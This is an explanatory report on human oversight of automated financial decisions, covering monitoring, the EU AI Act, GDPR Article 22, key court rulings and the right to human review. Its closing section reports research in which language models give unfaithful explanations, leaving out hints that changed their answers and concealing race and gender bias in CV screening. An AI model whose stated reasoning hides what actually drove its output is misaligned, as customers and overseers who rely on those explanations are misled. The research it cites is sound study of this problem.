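The main weakness of random sampling is that it can miss errors concentrated in a small group of cases. Suppose a complaints model makes a serious mistake in 1% of ordinary letters but in 30% of letters where the file contains a second call record, and that 2% of files contain one. The overall error rate is about 1.6%. A random sample of 200 letters would contain about three errors, compared with two if the rate were 1% for all letters, and the bank would not notice the difference. A sample of 100 letters from files with two call records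 would contain about 30 errors, but the bank would need to suspect the problem before it knew to draw that sample.

Geale also mentioned customer complaints and the ombudsman's experience as warning signs. These are useful for frozen accounts, because the customer knows straight away that something is wrong. They are much less useful for the overdraft letter, since a customer who believes a false letter has no reason to complain again.

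Limits on what a system may do can prevent some of the harm. For example, a bank could let its software hold a suspicious payment for two hours but require an analyst's approval to freeze the whole account. The tenant's card would then have worked all weekend. Mills expects retail finance to move towards tiered controls like these, with tighter limits on actions that are high in value or matter a lot to the customer.

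A limit usually applies to one action at a time, so it may not stop a large number of small errors. A refund agent with a £100 ceiling that wrongly refuses 10,000 customers £100 each costs them £1 million without exceeding its limit. Limits can also cause harm. If the two-hour hold expires before an analyst is free, a thief gets the money.

Monitoring means checking a system while it runs. Mills argues that testing a model before launch is no longer enough because models and the world around them keep changing, so firms need to look continuously for drift and unusual results. Fraud monitoring can reveal a possible problem quickly. If the number of frozen accounts doubles overnight, someone should ask why. Credit monitoring is slower, because a lender that makes 1,000 loans a month and measures defaults after a year will have made 12,000 loans before it has full results for the first month's.

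The last resort is to switch the system off. The bank needs an employee with the authority to do this outside office hours, and it needs a fallback. Turning off the fraud model ends the wrongful freezes but also lets real thefts through. Turning off the complaints model is safer, unless the bank has already laid off the handlers who used to write the letters. If many banks rent the same model, they may all need their fallback on the same day. Shutting down also does nothing for people whose cases the system has already decided, so the bank needs records good enough to find them.

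All these controls work best on errors that are frequent, similar or large. A firm will find an unusual case that doesn't noticeably change any of the metrics only if someone looks at it, either because triage selected it or the customer asked for a review.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains more on human oversight than the UK's financial rules do. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores. According to the Act's preamble, these uses are high-risk because they determine whether people can get money and essential services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and because they can discriminate or continue old patterns of discrimination. Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance are also classed as high-risk.

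The EU's list of high-risk systems explicitly excludes those used to detect financial fraud. The system that produced the designer's credit score would therefore count as high-risk, but the model that froze the tenant's account would not, although the freeze arguably did more immediate damage. The list also omits systems that draft replies to banking complaints.

Article 14 is about design. The developer must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the risk, the people overseeing it must be able to:

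- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each credit decision. It does require checks on individual matches from remote biometric identification systems. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The EU's lawmakers therefore could have required case-by-case review for lending but chose not to.

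Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which would rule out an underwriter who isn't allowed to change the result. The lender must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious enough risk, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is making or helping to make decisions about them. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

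Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the lender to explain clearly what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The designer could learn from this that a stranger's unpaid loan had raised the score, but Article 86 does not oblige the lender to reconsider. Any right to reconsideration has to come from data protection or consumer credit law.

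The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses. Until then, a European lender's duty to involve people in credit decisions comes mainly from other laws.

### US guidance on model risk

American bank regulators have long focused much more on whether someone properly challenges the model than on whether someone reviews its individual outputs. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who are independent of the developers, know enough to find a model's flaws and have enough influence to get them fixed. This standard resembles the UK's principles, and a committee of experts could meet it without ever seeing a customer's file.

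US federal regulators revised their model risk guidance in 2026 but did not say how banks should manage the risks of generative AI. Part of the difficulty is that the 2011 guidance described a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which fits a credit or fraud score well but not a letter about an overdraft. A bank that uses a language model for complaints therefore has to decide how much of the model risk process to apply and how many letters an employee should check against the file.

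## Which automated decisions data protection law restricts

Financial regulators mostly let firms choose which cases a person reviews. Data protection law also gives customers a say, but only over some decisions. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. The UK had the same rule until 5 February 2026, when a more permissive one replaced it.

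The decision to refuse the designer a credit card meets the test on almost any reading. It is harder to say whether the test covers the frozen account, the overdraft letter, or a triage system in which people review some cases and software decides the rest.

### A decision, solely automated, with a significant effect

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March, interprets the word broadly as a conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. This excludes mechanically applying a rule that a person has already set. For example, if a shop takes only certain payment cards, the terminal that rejects the others applies the shop's earlier decision without evaluating anyone.

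A lender's case for using this exclusion seems weak. It could argue that a person set the ceiling for the scores it accepts, so the software only applied a human decision to the designer. But the ceiling has no effect on anyone until the model has evaluated them, and that evaluation was automatic. The ICO gives a similar example of a real decision, in which a lettings platform analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, then automatically allows or blocks the lease.

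According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the rule's scope depends mostly on the word "solely". The 2017 guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection authorities, require human involvement to be more than a token review for a decision to fall outside the rule. Otherwise, a firm could escape the rule by having an employee press a button.

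A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or status, such as the cancellation of a contract or the refusal of a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The ICO's list of things to consider includes creditworthiness, access to a bank account and the provision or denial of insurance. Setting a price can also count. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) describes an insurer that infers from drivers' social media posts how safely they drive and bases their premiums on the result. The ICO treats this as automated decision-making even though the insurer hasn't refused anyone cover.

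The effect probably doesn't have to be bad for the customer either. The UK's separate rule for law enforcement refers to "adverse" effects, but the general rule does not. One of the ICO's examples is a bank whose software decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. On that view, the rule covers the applicants whom the designer's lender accepts automatically as well as those it refuses.

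### Prohibition or right to object

A French law of January 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive turned this into a general right not to be subject to automated decisions, and listed creditworthiness among the characteristics such decisions might assess. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, kept the right and added explicit references to profiling.

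Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to" such a decision. This wording left a dispute over whether a firm may automate freely until somebody objects, or may not make these decisions at all unless an exception applies. If a lender automatically refuses 10,000 people and 50 object, it has to justify 50 decisions on the first reading and 10,000 on the second.

Article 22's wording and its place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, just after the right to object, support reading it as a right that people must invoke. Its exceptions support reading it as a prohibition. The article lists the situations in which a firm may decide automatically and, for most of them, requires the firm to provide human intervention on request. If firms could automate everything until someone objected, a person covered by an exception would have nearly the same protection as a person outside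 it, and the list would serve little purpose. In practice, people also can't object to an automated decision they don't know about.

The Working Party interpreted Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, and the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in December 2023. On this reading, a firm can breach the article even if the person affected never invokes it, so an EU lender needs to identify an applicable exception before it receives its first application.

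### The three exceptions

A solely automated decision is lawful under Article 22(2) if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Lenders have most reason to use the contract exception, but it applies only when automation is "necessary". The Working Party read this narrowly, so automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. It accepted, however, that high volume can make human involvement impractical. Suppose an underwriter needs 20 minutes per application and has six productive hours a day. A lender with 3,000 applications a day would need about 167 underwriters and could reasonably argue that this is impractical. A lender with 30 applications a day would need only two. It may prefer software because it is cheaper and faster, but on the narrow reading that wouldn't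 make automation necessary.

The exception for decisions authorised by law applies only if that law also protects the person's interests. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example of what such a law might cover. A bank using the exception still has to identify such a law, because the preamble does not itself authorise any decisions.

Consent has to be free as well as explicit. A lender that offers only automated decisions will struggle to show that applicants consented freely. It would have a better case if applicants could choose between an instant automated decision and an underwriter's decision in three days, provided the second option was actually available and cost no more.

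Article 22(4) adds a condition for special category data, which include data on health, ethnicity and religion. Even where one of the exceptions applies, the firm can't base the decision on such data without explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest. This matters most for life and health insurers, who can hardly price a policy without medical information.

### The SCHUFA judgment

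The 2023 ruling came from a dispute about who makes a credit decision when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA to give access to the data it held and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its general method for calculating scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It added that it only informed its business customers, who made the decisions.

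The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

If a credit score couldn't itself count as a decision, there would be a gap in the legal protection of people like OQ. The agency would owe them nothing under the rules on automated decisions, because it had not decided anything. The lender would have made the decision, but it couldn't explain the score because it had never seen how the agency calculated it. If an employee at the lender signed the refusal, the lender could also say that its decision wasn't solely automated.

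The Court closed the gap in its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), ruling that the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and no person took part in it. On the score's effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

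Article 22 can therefore still apply when a person makes the final decision. An underwriter who almost always follows the agency's score may have so little influence that the agency, a separate company, has already made the important decision.

In deciding whether the lender relied "strongly" on the score, the Court used the finding that refusal nearly always followed a low score. But a high refusal rate can overstate the score's influence. Suppose a lender refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 95 of them on income alone, the score changed only two outcomes. If it would have refused only 20 of them without the score, the score changed 77. A better test would be how many outcomes would change without the score. An applicant has no way of finding this out, but a lender could measure it by rerunning its old cases without the score.

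The Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether section 31 of the German data protection act, which regulates scoring, could count as a law authorising it, so the judgment didn't ban credit scoring in Germany. The Court seriously doubted that the section was compatible with the GDPR. In February 2024 the German government proposed a replacement, section 37a, which would have authorised scoring but banned certain inputs, including home addresses and data from social networks. The bill lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed that November.

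SCHUFA announced a simpler score for 2026, built from 12 published criteria, which applicants should find easier to understand and check. This doesn't change its legal status, because a score on which a lender draws strongly is an automated decision even if it is transparent.

UK courts may take the judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU's legal system. If they don't follow it, a British credit agency could still argue that only its customers make decisions.

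### The UK's new rule

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Article 22A defines the decisions covered much as before, and explicitly states that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. But a UK lender using ordinary personal data no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make such a decision. It needs a lawful basis, as for any other use of personal data, and must provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which include human intervention on request.

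| Data used | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | Prohibited unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Allowed with safeguards |
| Special category data | One of those exceptions, plus explicit consent or substantial public interest | Explicit consent covering all the data used; or substantial public interest, plus either a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it |

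The small lender with 30 applications a day could therefore automate every decision in the UK without showing that automation was necessary. The designer could no longer argue that software should never have made the decision, but would still have the right to have a person review it afterwards.

The stricter UK rule applies if a decision is based even partly on special category data, and lenders could come under it unintentionally. A model that reads raw bank transactions may pick up payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union. What such a payment reveals about health or belief, if anything, depends on the details, but a model with access to every payee's name could well be inferring such things. A lender that wants to rely on the permissive rule has good reason to remove these payments from the data first.

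Article 22B also stops firms from making solely automated decisions on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest". This is a purpose, such as preventing crime, that the law has approved in advance, so the firm doesn't have to weigh it against the effect on the people concerned. A bank that uses this basis for fraud controls may not let software freeze accounts by itself. To automate the freeze, the bank needs a different basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which requires it to consider the effect on customers.

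Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect. Parliament has to approve these regulations but can't ordinarily amend them. A minister could use the power to make the rule stricter, for instance by saying that a reviewer who sees only a score isn't meaningfully involved. A minister could also use it to exempt short account freezes from the rule. Ministers can add to the safeguards too, but they can't use those regulations to amend Article 22C.

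### When human involvement is meaningful

With the UK's definition resting on one adjective, a lot depends on how the ICO interprets it. Under the March draft, a person who is meaningfully involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
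- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects this involvement in every decision about a person. In its example, software flags an employee, and a manager looks at the employee's clocking-in data and then decides whether to issue a warning for lateness. Typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. Neither does designing the system, because that happens long before any particular case. Someone has to examine the case before the decision takes effect, and in the draft the ICO also asks firms to record what that person did.

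UK law requires firms to consider how far a decision depends on profiling when they judge whether human involvement is meaningful because, according to the ICO, complex profiling is hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge. An underwriter who receives only the designer's 7% can do little except accept it or guess, but one who can also see the unpaid loan on the file and telephone the designer about it can make their own decision.

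These five criteria cover what the reviewer can do and what the reviewer does, but they don't require the reviewer to find a minimum number of errors. A trained underwriter with full authority could read every file, miss most of the model's mistakes because of automation bias, and still arguably meet all five. The law could then treat the decisions as human even though the review had hardly improved them.

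The guidance is the ICO's draft interpretation, and a court could read the Act differently. Firms that design their processes around the guidance should expect some of the details to change.

The largest penalty involving Article 22 comes from outside finance. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824.99 million, and Uber has appealed. Rijo connects the fine with automated decisions under Article 22 and gives fraud software deactivating a driver as a typical example. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already ruled against Uber on this subject in April 2023, finding that employees' part in deactivating several drivers was little more than symbolic.

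Banks have reason to follow the appeal because their fraud controls work much like Uber's. Software flags someone for suspected fraud and cuts off their access to money, possibly before any employee has examined the evidence. But a ruling against Uber wouldn't automatically settle how the law treats a short bank freeze, because a driver who loses an account loses a livelihood, possibly for good, while most bank customers whose accounts are frozen regain access.

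### A freeze that the bank lifts the next day

If the tenant's bank had employed a weekend analyst who lifted the freeze on Saturday morning, it might have argued that a person had reviewed the case and that a one-night freeze wasn't significant.

The analyst's review came too late to change the freeze's status as an automated decision. Software froze the account with nobody involved, and the tenant spent the night without a card as a result. The later decision to unfreeze the account was a separate one, made by the analyst.

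A better argument is that the freeze is short. The Working Party lists a prolonged or permanent impact among the signs of a significant effect, so a short freeze is less likely to qualify. But a prolonged impact isn't required, and someone can lose a flat because of a freeze that lasts a few hours. The ICO says only that a freeze on suspicion of fraud "can be" a significant decision.

A bank that freezes 500 accounts in a weekend can't tell which customers are about to pay a deposit and which won't notice. The ICO says that unless a firm is confident it can identify which people will be significantly affected, it should apply the safeguards to all of them. For most banks, that means applying the safeguards to every full freeze.

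An EU bank would also need an exception. The contract exception looks fairly strong here, because no analyst could approve each freeze in time. It is stronger for holding the £4,000 payment than for freezing the whole account. If a hold would have protected the money equally well, the bank will find it hard to show that disabling the tenant's card was necessary. A two-hour hold may not significantly affect most people, so a bank can reduce its legal risk by choosing a milder action, without adding reviewers.

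### An employee who approves every memo

Suppose a lender uses a language model to write a credit memo for each application. The memo summarises the applicant's finances and recommends approval or refusal, and an underwriter signs it. Over three months, the underwriter signs 500 memos without changing any.

The lender can't tell whether that record is bad without knowing how often the model is wrong. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, 500 memos contain about ten errors on average. Assuming errors are independent, an underwriter who caught only half of them would have less than a 1% chance of leaving all 500 memos unchanged. In that case, either the underwriter isn't really checking or something prevents them from acting on what they find. If the model is wrong only once in 1,000 memos, the same underwriter would have about a 78% chance of changing nothing, so the record would be unremarkable.

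The legal test is about what the underwriter did. Records showing that the underwriter opened the bank statements, questioned some of the figures and had the authority to refuse would support the lender. The records would not support the lender if they showed that the underwriter spent 40 seconds on each memo and never opened an attachment, even if every recommendation was correct.

In the EU, the reasoning in SCHUFA may leave the lender in a weaker position. If the underwriter draws strongly on the memo, the memo could count as the automated decision, much as the credit agency's score did. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA concerned two separate companies and a gap between their duties, whereas here one lender controls the whole process. But a court worried about firms avoiding Article 22 by having a person sign off would have an obvious precedent.

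The overdraft letter raises the same doubt about the handler's signature, and another about whether the effect on the customer is significant. The ICO considers that using generative AI to summarise a meeting usually falls outside the rules, because a summary is unlikely to affect anyone significantly. It also warns firms that misidentifying the decision leads to mistakes about the other elements. In this case the decision is the refusal to repay £180, and the summary is a step towards it. Losing £180 may be trivial for some customers and mean missed rent for others, and a bank that handles thousands of these complaints will probably have both.

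### The 8,000 cases that nobody reviews

In the earlier triage example, reviewers saw the riskiest 2,000 of 10,000 cases. Suppose the cases are loan applications, and the reviewers meet the ICO's criteria and finish before the lender sends its answer. Then the 2,000 reviewed decisions aren't solely automated, but the other 8,000 are.

The test applies to each decision, so the lender can't average the two groups and claim that its process as a whole has human involvement. It also doesn't help that the 8,000 were low-risk, because legal protection doesn't depend on whether a decision is correct. With an error rate of 0.5%, about 40 people received a wrong decision, and the other 7,960 or so have the same protection as they do.

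Spot checks don't solve this. If someone reviews a random 300 of the 8,000 decisions before they go out, the other 7,700 are still solely automated. If the review happens afterwards, all 8,000 are solely automated. The ICO says ad hoc checking isn't sufficient because some decisions won't be checked. Random samples are still useful for checking the error rate, but they don't change the legal status of the cases outside the sample.

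The lender could have people review all 8,000 applications properly, at the £48,000 calculated earlier. In the UK, it could instead accept that the decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards, which would be much cheaper. If 1% of the 8,000 applicants asked for human intervention and each request cost £30 to handle, the bill would be £2,400. An EU lender can do the same if an exception applies, and with 10,000 applications to process it may well be able to show necessity. The law therefore doesn't rule out triage, but the firm must treat the unreviewed cases as solely automated decisions.

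In some systems, sorting cases is itself a significant decision. The ICO gives the example of a hospital whose software ranks incoming patients by urgency without human involvement. A patient who waits too long can come to harm even if a doctor makes every treatment decision. A loan applicant placed low in the underwriter's queue usually waits only an extra day or two. But a bank that sorts reports of stolen money this way is closer to the hospital, because a victim at the back of the queue may lose the chance to recover the money.

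### The EU's proposed amendment

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several EU data laws. The proposal contains two changes that matter to lenders. First, it would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a significant decision may be solely automated "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. Second, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025), a firm could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have reached the same outcome.

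EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected to both. It argued that the proposal turned a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that the looser test of necessity would give firms much more discretion. It expected automated decisions to become the default in areas such as employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

The objection to the structure seems the weaker of the two. The wording "may only where" still forbids everything outside the list. It also removes the reference to a "right", which had allowed firms to argue that people must object first. The change could still affect outcomes, because a court might read exceptions to a prohibition more narrowly than conditions on a permission, but the same three exceptions would remain.

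The change to the contract exception would have a much larger effect. A lender has to decide on every applicant before signing a contract. If having an underwriter available no longer counts against automation, almost any automated credit decision could qualify as necessary for the contract, and the small lender with 30 applications a day would be in the same position as the one with 3,000. The applicant would still have the right to human intervention afterwards. EU law on credit decisions would then be fairly close to the UK's new rule.

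EU governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, restored the old structure early on. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council compromise that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. In April, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from the country chairing the talks, confirmed that the next draft kept the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the rights-based wording, as several governments had asked.

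The same note kept the looser reading of necessity in recital 38 of the preamble, so automation could be necessary for a contract even if the decision could be made another way. Recitals don't create rules of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, so lenders could still gain most of what the Commission had offered them. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), combined the traditional right with a similar recital.

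AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech industry association, reports that Germany and seven other countries had the package taken off the Council's agenda at the end of June because they wanted more time. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that ambassadors considered another compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed a 179-page negotiating position on 21 October. The last-minute changes it describes concerned trade secrets and the burden on small companies, so the spring compromise on Article 22 probably survived into the October text.

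The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and the privacy group noyb rated 248 of those from the centre-right European People's Party as weakening privacy. Rijo found no date for Parliament's vote in the Council's document, and the two institutions can't start negotiating until that vote has taken place. The current Article 22 still applies, so an EU lender that relies on the contract exception has to show why an underwriter couldn't have made the decision.

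## What the right to human review requires

When software alone makes a significant decision about a customer, the customer can demand that a person review it, whether or not the software made a mistake. The lender that refused the designer a credit card must therefore give them an honest explanation and, if they ask, a real review, but it does not have to approve the card.

### Three rights in the EU, four in the UK

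Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, express their point of view and contest the decision. It applies when a firm relies on the contract or consent exception. If a firm relies on a law that authorises automated decisions, that law must contain its own safeguards.

The fourth safeguard in Article 22C of the UK GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) is information about the decision itself. All four safeguards apply to every solely automated decision with a significant effect. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO describes the new system as a "right of challenge with safeguards". The new system isn't retroactive (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*), so a refusal from January 2026 still falls under the old Article 22.

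The fourth safeguard changes when a customer gets an explanation. Firms in both the EU and the UK have to disclose automated decision-making and its logic when they collect someone's data, and again if the person asks for a copy of the data. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) adds a third occasion for UK firms, when they make the decision. The lender should therefore tell the designer why it refused without being asked.

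### Intervention after the decision

Human involvement happens before a decision takes effect, such as when an underwriter assesses an application before the lender replies. If that involvement is meaningful, the decision isn't solely automated. Human intervention happens afterwards, at the customer's request. For example, an underwriter might review the application because the applicant objected to the decision.

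Oddly, these rules therefore entitle applicants to a review when software refuses them, even if the refusal was correct, but not when an underwriter properly examines the file and wrongly refuses them.

According to *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance, the person doing this review needs much the same authority and training as someone meaningfully involved before the decision, and the firm should again record what they did. The reviewer should have all the relevant data and original facts the system used, and should consider any new evidence from the customer. Spot checks don't satisfy the right, because the customer has to be able to start the review.

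The ICO also expects a person to review "any reconsideration of the decision before it is applied". That wording seems to let a lender rerun its software on corrected data, as long as someone examines the new result and is free to reject it. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the final wording may be clearer.

A firm must act on a request without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the customer has made several, but it must explain the extension to the customer within the first month.

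Three months may be a tolerable wait for a credit card, but even three days was too long for the tenant whose account the bank froze on Friday night. The tenant could argue that "undue delay" means hours when a bank has cut off someone's money. That seems right, since the month is only an outer limit. But the ICO sets no shorter deadline for urgent cases, so an analyst on duty at the weekend would help the tenant more than the right does.

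### The refused card, step by step

Suppose the designer applies to a UK lender on 2 March. The lender explains in its privacy notice that software will make the decision using the application and a credit reference agency's file. The designer receives a refusal seconds after applying.

A letter that said only "you did not meet our lending criteria" would give the designer nothing to challenge. The ICO suggests that someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender should also disclose whether another company's data influenced the result. A better letter would say that software estimated a 7% risk of serious arrears, that the lender automatically refuses anyone above 6%, and that the agency's file showed an unpaid loan of £2,300. It would also explain how to ask for a review.

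On 4 March the designer replies, "That isn't my loan. Please get someone to look at this." This is enough to express a view, request human intervention and contest the decision, and the ICO expects people to do all three at once. The lender has until 4 April to respond.

The designer attaches a letter from the company that made the loan, confirming that the borrower has the designer's name but a different date of birth. The designer should also ask the credit reference agency to correct its file, or the next lender may refuse for the same reason. The reviewer already has the evidence, so they don't need to wait for the agency.

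An underwriter compares the dates of birth, removes the loan and reruns the model. The estimated risk falls to 4%, below the lender's 5% threshold for automatic acceptance. The underwriter sees no other problem and offers the card.

The designer can ask for a review even if every entry in the file was correct. They might explain that their income looks irregular because their main client pays quarterly, and enclose a new twelve-month contract. The lender has complied if the underwriter reads the contract and considers it, even if they still refuse, but not if they reply within a minute that the system's decision is final.

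In both versions the designer supplies information the model didn't have. Reviewers in the lending experiments were most useful when they had such information, so an underwriter who adds little by checking scores in advance might still do well with cases that customers contest.

If the review goes badly, the designer can complain to the lender. Once the lender has given its final response or eight weeks have passed, she or he can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can award compensation. The ICO can enforce data protection law but doesn't award compensation, and it may be slow to act. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics were threatening legal action over thousands of complaints they accused the regulator of ignoring. Few people would sue over a credit card, though a court can award damages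 and order a lender to comply.

None of these routes is likely to end with an order to issue the card. A lender that has given proper reasons and properly reviewed the decision can still refuse.

### What the lender has to explain

In the leading case on explanations, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract costing €10 a month. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found CK's credit standing insufficient. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic blog post about the case. An Austrian court held that the agency had failed to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the decision. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

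According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22) that the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it wouldn't be concise or intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

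Before this judgment, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to have an individual decision explained, since Article 22(3) doesn't mention one. The Court found the right in Article 15, which covers access to personal data. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) notes that the Court tied the explanation's purpose to Article 22(3), because people need the explanation to express a view and contest the decision. National courts still disagree about whether Article 15 requires this explanation when a decision isn't solely automated.

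The agency couldn't refuse just by calling its method a trade secret. A firm that wants to withhold information on that ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. National law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. Mike warns that this procedure may still leave people with too little information to look for bias or errors. But the most useful fact for the designer, that the estimate would have been 4% without the loan, reveals almost nothing about the model's weights.

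Regulators have also fined companies for poor explanations. In 2022 the Swedish data protection authority fined Klarna Bank because its privacy notice listed the types of data it used for credit decisions but not the circumstances that always led to a refusal. In September 2025 the Hamburg authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had automatically refused credit cards to people with good credit standing. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025) explains that the company broke the rules by failing to give those people adequate reasons when they asked. According to datenschutz notizen, it had sent them boilerplate. The authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated.

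Under an Austrian ruling from the same month, a company that is allowed to automate a decision must still explain it. An energy supplier rejected an online customer within about a minute, using a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The data protection authority accepted that the supplier could rely on the contract exception, but reprimanded it for failing to explain its system. KSV1870 had no contract with the customer and couldn't use that exception, so the authority barred it from scoring the customer for automated decisions without consent.

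### Turning a score into reasons

A common way to explain a score is SHAP, a method that divides the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline among the inputs. Suppose the designer's lender has a simple model in which only two inputs matter:

| What the file shows | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 3.0% |
| Unpaid loan only | 3.6% |
| Irregular income only | 4.0% |
| Both | 7.0% |

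SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each one's effect. The loan adds 0.6 percentage points if it comes first and 3.0 if it comes second, an average of 1.8. Irregular income adds 1.0 or 3.4, an average of 2.2. Together they account for the four points between the baseline and the designer's 7%.

A letter based on these figures would accurately give irregular income as the main reason, which the designer can't dispute. Removing the loan would lower the estimate from 7% to 4%, and the lender would accept. But the designer might subtract the loan's 1.8 points from 7%, get 5.2% and conclude that correcting the file wouldn't be enough for automatic acceptance. The comparison the Court of Justice suggested would be more useful here.

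That kind of explanation also has a weakness, because several different changes might have reversed the decision and the lender chooses which to mention. A steady income would also have got the designer accepted, at 3.6%. A lender that mentioned only this would be truthful but would leave out the one fact worth contesting. It would be better to list every important input that would change the result if it were wrong.

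Mike also reports a more basic objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She argues that explanations added afterwards are inadequate for high-stakes decisions and that firms should use models people can understand directly. That seems achievable for a score with a dozen inputs but is much harder for a language model.

### When a language model writes the reasons

A bank can ask a language model why it recommended refusing an applicant, and the model will produce a fluent answer. But that answer is also generated text, and it may not describe what led to the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led to the model's output.

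*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) gives a simple example of a model getting an answer right but explaining incorrectly how it got there. The researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

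Models' explanations also leave out things that influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Claude's explanations were longer on average when they omitted the hint, so a bank shouldn't treat a detailed explanation as a sign that it is faithful.

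The experiments closest to lending involve job applications. In *Race and Gender Bias As An Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had models screen CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender. In realistic settings, several models favoured Black and female candidates, but their written reasoning did not show this bias.

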